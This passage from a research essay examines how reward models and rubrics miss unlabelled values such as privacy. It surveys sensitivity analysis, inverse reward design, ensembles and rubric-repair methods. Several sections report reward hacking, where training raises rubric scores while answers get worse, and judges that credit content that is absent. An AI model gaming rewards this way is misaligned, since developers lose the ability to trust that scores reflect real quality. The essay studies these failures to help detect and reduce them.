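where f is the weight's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) over the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of ratings). An omitted value that explains less than this share of both the leftover ratings and helpfulness can't reduce the weight on helpfulness to zero. In the example, RV is 67%, so helpfulness clearly matters, though its exact weight is uncertain. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change the 67%, because the t-value and the square root grow together.

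Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of people in Darfur, where those injured in attacks on their villages held somewhat more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%, or 7.6% for the estimate only to lose statistical significance. They used sex as a benchmark for judging whether a hidden variable could be that strong, because the attackers had targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden variable as strong as sex would explain 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes and 1% of the variation in injury, too little to eliminate the effect. A variable three times as strong as sex would shrink the effect to about a third of its size.

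In an annotation project, a developer could use accuracy, which is labelled, as a benchmark for privacy, which is not. The developer would measure how much of the ratings and of helpfulness accuracy explains after accounting for the other labelled values, then suppose that privacy is k times as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett show that reusing the accuracy figures directly can mislead, because omitting privacy distorts them too, and they give a formula that corrects for this. If accuracy explains 10% of the remaining variation in helpfulness, privacy would explain k × 0.10/0.90, which is about 11% if the two are equally strong (k = 1).

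This correction assumes that the omitted value is unrelated to the labelled ones. That is doubtful for privacy if the form also covers tact or harm. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) cautions that earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the variables in a regression are correlated with the omitted one.

Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the formula to flexible machine-learning models and multiply it by |ρ|, the size of the correlation between the errors caused by the omission. Setting |ρ| to 1 is the most pessimistic choice. They apply the method to the effect on savings of being eligible for a 401(k), an American workplace pension. Using one model, they estimate the effect at $9,002. If unrecorded features of employers, such as matching contributions, explained about 4% of the leftover variation in savings and 3% of that in eligibility, the effect could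 be anywhere from $4,808 to $13,196.

Hidden employer features could have overturned the result if they were as influential as income, but not if they were only a quarter as influential. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that the first scenario is implausible because income probably affects people's choice of job more than any hidden feature of the employer does. Developers who say that privacy can't matter more than accuracy would need a similar argument.

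Explained variation is a poor measure of how much a value matters when that value is rarely at stake. In the dataset where only 4% of pairs differ in privacy, a privacy weight of 1 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the differences between answers, but it reverses the ranking in 43% of the pairs that do differ.

A more basic problem arises if annotators judge only which letter is more helpful. Privacy then explains none of the leftover variation, so R²_Y and the bias are both zero. A bias of zero is correct for the question annotators answered, but it doesn't limit how much privacy would matter in an overall judgement. The developer therefore still has to vary b directly, as in the tipping-point test.

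### Every reward that fits the labels

The methods so far vary one number at a time. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider whole reward functions. They translate each piece of feedback into a constraint, such as "the first path earns no more than the second". The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one.

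Their alternative starts from the use that the developer has in mind. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They choose the x that minimises

max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set,

and report that worst-case loss as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is. If the aim is to estimate by how much someone prefers one option to another, the solution is simple. Find the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows, M and m, and answer with the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The error is then at most (M − m)/2.

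Lazzati and Metelli tried this on a simulated three-lane road, where an imaginary person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They estimated how much Alice prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, which includes zero, so it was still unclear which driver she prefers. The method's estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64.

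Suppose the weight on helpfulness is known to be 2 and b is between 0 and 1. Letter A's lead over letter B is then between −2.8 and 0.2, with a midpoint of −1.3. If the developer has to choose a letter, choosing A could lose as much as 2.8, while choosing B could lose at most 0.2. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would therefore choose B, even without any privacy labels.

This result depends on translating the labels correctly. If an annotator says that A is more helpful, the proper constraint is that A has the higher h. A developer who reads the label as an overall preference would require 2 − 3b to be at least 1.8, which limits b to 0.067 or less. The feasible set would then exclude the correct weight of 1, so a worst-case calculation would not protect against it.

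Published sensitivity analyses of real preference data are hard to find. Lazzati and Metelli's example is a simulation, and Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for preference datasets without carrying one out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work on preference learning for AI alignment that dealt with confounding from users' own characteristics. Someone may since have run such an analysis under another name, but it doesn't appear to be standard practice. The tipping-point test needs only a reward model, a set of answers and some privacy scores, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

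### Whether wide ranges are any use

William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran played it down in 1977 because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The same objection applies to reward models, because a developer has to choose one to release and a range of 0 to 100% doesn't help with that choice.

Choosing the simplest model consistent with the labels clearly doesn't lead to a good decision about the flatmate's reference. That model gives privacy a weight of zero because nobody asked about privacy. Scientists usually prefer simple explanations, but Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and also asks whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions.

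A wide range can still support a decision when one option risks a much larger loss than the other, as with A and B. The objection is stronger when several unlabelled values conflict. Suppose the landlord's interest in knowing about the debts also deserves a weight between 0 and 1, and A is better by 3 on that value. A's lead then ranges from −2.8 to 3.2, and the worst-case rule narrowly switches to A. A critic could make almost any ranking look fragile by imagining enough values, and the choice would depend on whose list of values the developer used.

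At that point the developer needs more labels and can use the calculation to choose them. Manski argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the conflict between strong conclusions and credible ones. In the comparison of two chatbots, the developer could collect 100 of the missing judgements, chosen at random, and estimate m with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Because m affects only 30% of the total, this would add an error of about 1.5 points to the overall share.

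For a column that doesn't exist yet, the most informative pairs have tipping weights near the middle of the plausible range. If the weight b could be anything from 0 to 1, the developer could show people two letters, one more helpful by 0.5 and the other more discreet by 2, and ask which is better all things considered. The tipping weight is 0.5, so a clear majority for the discreet letter would rule out the lower half of the range. Four questions, each aimed at the middle of what remains, would narrow the range to a sixteenth of its original width, though each would need enough people to average out the noise in their answers.

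A common alternative is to train several reward models and label the pairs on which they disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train one language model to write answers that provoke little disagreement and another to reply with alternatives that provoke as much as possible. In their experiments, which used a synthetic judge in place of people, disagreement was a useful sign of error. They also warn that the models may agree on a wrong preference. This is likely for privacy if every model learned from the same helpfulness labels, because all of them would put b near zero and rank A above B. The tipping-point test would still show that this ranking is fragile, because it holds for less than a tenth of the range of b from 0 to 1.

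## Learners that treat silence as uncertainty

The worst-case rule could choose the discreet letter without any privacy labels, but only because the developer had supplied a range for the weight b. A learner could instead identify the weights it has no evidence about and keep those uncertain. Robotics researchers developed several ways to do this between 2017 and 2021, mostly for simple tasks and simulated worlds. More recent work on language models uses parts of the idea.

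### A reward as evidence about what its designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with weights for these goals and tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

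Their alternative treats the reward Alice wrote as an observation about the reward she meant. It assumes that she was likely to write a given reward if it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the weights she meant, and φ̃ the average features (so much grass, so much dirt) of the routes that w̃ produces on those maps. The robot's belief about w is then

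P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the belief about w before seeing Alice's reward. β is larger if Alice is a better designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she might have written.

Alice's maps have no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward function she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. Training a reward model on pairs that never differ in privacy also leaves the privacy weight where it started, but that weight is a single number. The robot instead keeps a range of possible values for the lava weight, so a planner can take that uncertainty into account.

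A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still drive through it. If the robot maximises expected reward, it uses the average of the possible weights, and when the average for lava is zero, it drives through just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample many possible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case score. On simulated test maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava much more reliably than the literal one.

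A worst-case score also needs a reference point. Suppose that the privacy weight b could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and that a letter with p = 0 counts as neutral. The worst score for answer A, which mentions the debts and the depression, is 2 − 3 = −1. Answer B scores 1.8, so the rule picks B. But if we measure both letters relative to A, A scores 0 and B's worst score is −0.2 − 3 = −3.2, so the rule picks A. In the experiments, the best reference point was the average behaviour on the training maps, which in effect treats familiar behaviour as safe. This reference point would help the flatmate only if letters in the developer's own tests had rarely disclosed anything.

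*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of these rewards as observations. If one environment contained lava, the designer's reward for it could reveal how bad lava is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this method assumes that both the set of rewards the designer chose from and the way the robot plans are known. To apply the method to a rubric, a developer would also have to know which prompts the rubric's writers had in mind.

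### Preferences in a world that people have arranged

People forget to mention many of their preferences because the world already satisfies them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the state of the world as evidence of what people want. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates the idea with a house of cards. Nobody has to tell a visitor not to knock it down, because someone must have cared enough to build it.

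The algorithm considers the pasts that could have led to the present state and how likely they are under each possible reward. Suppose a vase stands in a corridor. Someone who doesn't care about it has a 5% chance of breaking it on any day, and someone careful has a 0.1% chance. The chance that the vase is still there after 60 days is 5% with the careless person and 94% with the careful one. A robot that began with even odds should now be 95% confident that people care about the vase. But if the vase is on a high shelf, where even a careless person would break it only 0.1% of the time, its survival is no evidence that people care about it.

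The equivalent for the flatmate might be a collection of real reference letters. Flatmates often know about each other's illnesses, so if their letters almost never mention them, most writers probably think such disclosures are wrong. But the writers might also leave illnesses out because landlords don't ask or because they fear a lawsuit. People's behavior reflects their circumstances as well as their values, so how well a learner can infer those values depends on how accurately it models the circumstances.

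### When saying nothing is a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of behaviour as a choice between options, even when nobody lists the options. If a person can switch a robot off, the options are to stop it where it is or to let it finish. Doing nothing is then evidence that the person preferred to let it finish:

P(no objection) = σ(β · (r(finished) − r(stopped))).

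With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with silence as one of the answers. The person stays silent 73% of the time if finishing is better by 1, and 27% of the time if it is worse by 1. One silence therefore favours "better" over "worse" by 2.7 to 1, and ten independent silences favour it by about 22,000 to 1.

These odds assume that the person is always paying attention. If they notice the robot's actions only one time in ten, they stay silent 97% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second. Ten silences then favour "better" by only 1.6 to 1. A learner that wrongly assumed full attention would be almost certain from very weak evidence. The chance of noticing plays the same role as the chance that an annotator tags a value in a norm dataset, and a learner can't infer either from silence alone.

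The flatmate's silence is not evidence of anything, because the flatmate never sees the letter and so cannot object to it. The same is true of an annotator's silence when the form has no place for an objection. Other people could object but stay silent because they find it awkward or expect nothing to change. Jeon and colleagues also cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they had expected of it, so someone used to indiscreet chatbots may let another disclosure pass. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can be wrong about the options a person had, and that it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand if its model of the person is wrong.

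They also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has decided that a gentle push wasn't enough. In annotation, a person who uses a comment box to complain about a letter's tone has at least read the letter and found the box. If that person doesn't mention the depression, the omission is better evidence that they aren't concerned about it than an empty box would be.

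### Corrections that no known feature explains

The roboticist Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied a related problem in papers from 2020 and 2021. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop, and its reward has weights for speed and height but none for the laptop. A person pushes the arm aside. An ordinary learner can attribute the push only to speed or height, so it might infer that the person likes slow routes.

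Bobu and colleagues had the robot also estimate β in the formula above, which measures how rational the push looked under the best available weights. If even those weights made the push look almost random, the robot's features were probably incomplete, and it learned little from the push. In the later work, the person taught the robot the missing feature by guiding its arm from places where the feature was strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it was weak.

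A chatbot developer could look for similar surprises in users' edits. Suppose users keep deleting the mention of the flatmate's depression from drafts, which lowers helpfulness by 0.1 each time. A reward model that follows 2h predicts that a user will prefer the edited letter 45% of the time, so one edit is unremarkable. Twenty in a row would have a probability below one in eight million, which should make the developer ask what the model is missing.

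This only works if people can act on the missing value, which annotators who must choose the more helpful letter can't do.

### Would several reward models notice the gap?

One way to represent uncertainty with language models is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust any score on which they disagree. A cautious developer might rank answers by the lowest score each receives. Suppose three models all give helpfulness a weight of 2 but give privacy weights of −0.4, 0 and 0.4. They score answer A at 3.2, 2.0 and 0.8, and all score answer B at 1.8, so B wins because its lowest score is higher. If all three models had a privacy weight of −0.4, A would win by 3.2 to 1.8, and there would be no disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

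Whether the models disagree depends on why the labels are missing. If the answers in each pair never differed in privacy, models built from the same pretrained model will probably keep the same leaning, with some variation from the random weights in each new output layer. Models from different families are more likely to disagree, as Llama and Gemma did about words for agency and communion.

If the answers did differ but annotators judged only helpfulness, even a varied ensemble fails, because every member learns the same wrong weight from the labels. Disagreement among the members can therefore show where evidence is lacking, but not whether all the labels measure the wrong thing.

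*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this argument experimentally. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members still shared some errors.

### Judges that withhold a verdict

A developer can also express uncertainty about weights directly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program should name a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. If the weights on helpfulness and privacy add up to 1, A and B tie at a privacy weight of about 3%. The program would therefore name B if the rubric guarantees privacy at least 5%, but would name no winner if the rubric allows any weights.

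Language models don't reliably hold back in this way. Pan and colleagues gave six open models a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The instructions required the models to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted, and forbade them to count which answer won on more criteria. The models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer had won on more criteria.

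Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. They did less well with ordinary text. When a rubric didn't specify how to trade off its criteria, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

When a learner withholds fewer verdicts, people can disagree more often with the ones it adds. In HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings, Pan and colleagues began with verdicts for pairs where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. People's overall preferences contradicted 0.9% of these verdicts. Adding limits on the criteria's weights settled a further 2.5% of pairs, but people disagreed with 3.9% of the new verdicts.

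Uncertainty about the scores can matter more than uncertainty about the weights. In another dataset, MultiPref, Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall preference from that person's own scores on the criteria and were wrong 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of other people's scores instead, the error rate rose to 28.8%.

Their method covers only criteria that the rubric lists. If privacy isn't among them, the program will confidently choose A because A is more helpful than B. Pan and colleagues also point out that the person may not be indifferent between two answers even if the answers score equally under every allowed weighting.

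### Repairs that can add a criterion

Because training on a fixed rubric can make answers worse while their scores rise, several teams have tried to repair the rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight remain once duplicates are removed, and these are added to the rubric for that training step.

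Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the training gradient is at most

G · Σ |w_k|,

where the sum runs over the criteria missing from the rubric, and G depends on how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover a criterion with the wrong weight, and here a language model chose the weights.

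The extra criteria improved general quality, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. With a correction for length, the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Adding the same fixed list of general criteria to every rubric lowered the uncorrected win rate to 44.4%, so the benefit seems to come from criteria that fit the particular prompt.

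This method could add privacy to a rubric, but only if the answers differ in how they treat it, because the instructions forbid the language model to introduce criteria from its own knowledge. If 4% of pairs differ in discretion, as in the earlier example, eight pairs give a 28% chance of at least one such difference each time the prompt comes up. The model would also have to identify the difference and rate it as important. The ten most common themes among the new criteria included reproducibility, practicality and organisation, but none concerned people outside the conversation.

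In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. A language model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. In one example, the rubric asks for the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. If a judge confirms the answer has a serious defect, another step revises the rubric so the answer loses marks. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

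Averaged over nine test sets, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. In training experiments with three small models, they produced the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The rubrics hardly grew (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so most of the improvement probably came from better criteria rather than more of them. It was important that the model wrote an actual bad answer, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects.

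This approach doesn't depend on what the trained model writes. An attacker could invent a persuasive letter that reveals the depression even if ordinary samples never do. But one language model did the attacking, judging and revising in the main experiments, so if it overlooks a value in one role, it may well overlook it in the other two. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model has the same weakness.

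*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds something new in a more limited way. Its full method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and gives each group a "failure clause", which cancels all of the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points but hardly changed the ordinary reward. The model trained with ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher on the physicians' held-out criteria than the one trained with the ordinary rubric, a gain that recovered less than half of the loss.

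### Repairs that only limit the pressure

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step to make shortcuts less reliable. For example, a model that starts every answer with a neat summary to satisfy "well-organized" earns nothing for the summary when that criterion is dropped. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, so the rewards remain comparable.

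For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the score from a stronger judge that played no part in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the judge used in training kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
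| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none. Almost every setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both disappear only 25% of the time, compared with 50% when they are dropped together.

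Rubric Dropout can't restore a value that the rubric omits. Dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies an answer's average advantage over the others by 1 − f, before the training algorithm rescales the rewards. If the rubric omits privacy, discretion earns a letter no advantage under the full rubric, so it earns none under any subset. The subsets resemble an ensemble whose members all omit the same value.

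*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the wording and weights of criteria during training but deliberately preserves what the original rubric required, so it also rules out adding a new value. It does address the problem of judges giving credit for missing content. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion asked for, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. A new privacy criterion could have the same problem, and it would do little if the judge gave credit regardless of what the letter revealed.

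| Repair | What changes | Could it add privacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | New criteria from differences between answers | Yes, if the answers differ in discretion |
| *Rubric Armor* | New or revised criteria from deliberately bad answers | Yes, if the language model thinks of it and objects |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Only through a failure clause |
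| Fan and Yoon | Clearer wording and new weights | No |
| *Rubric Dropout* | A random subset at each step | No |

The reported gains are in overall quality, so they don't show how often a repair finds a value that the rubric's writers overlooked. A more direct test would remove an important criterion from a good rubric and count how often each method puts it back.

### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose an unknown terrain is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. Entering and avoiding it are both worth 0 on average, so caution reduces the risk without raising the average. If the possible values are −100 and +10, entering is worth −45 on average and caution is clearly right. In both cases, a robot does better still, averaging 4, if it can ask first for a penalty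 of 1 and then enter only if the terrain is good.

A disclosure to a landlord is closer to the second case because nobody can take it back. But some disclosures are worth making. If a user wants help telling a paramedic what an unconscious flatmate has taken, a chatbot that avoids unfamiliar disclosures could do serious harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using this kind of uncertainty well would depend on asking the designer questions, and the same is probably true for chatbots. But they can't ask about everything. Any two letters differ in countless unlabelled ways, most of them trivial, and a chatbot that treated them all with equal caution would never finish a draft. Someone still has to decide which differences deserve caution, and that person can forget privacy just as someone writing a rubric can.

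A learner also has to represent a difference before it can be uncertain about it. In a harder version of the lava experiment, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava about as well as before. But all the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these familiar labels, so some of it looked like the target.

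A reward built only from ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence has the same defect, because those ratings omit the disclosure, so it can't affect the calculation of how uncertain the reward should be. A language model that reads the whole letter is better placed, because it already represents privacy and may need only a reason to give it some weight. This is less certain for values that people have barely put into words.
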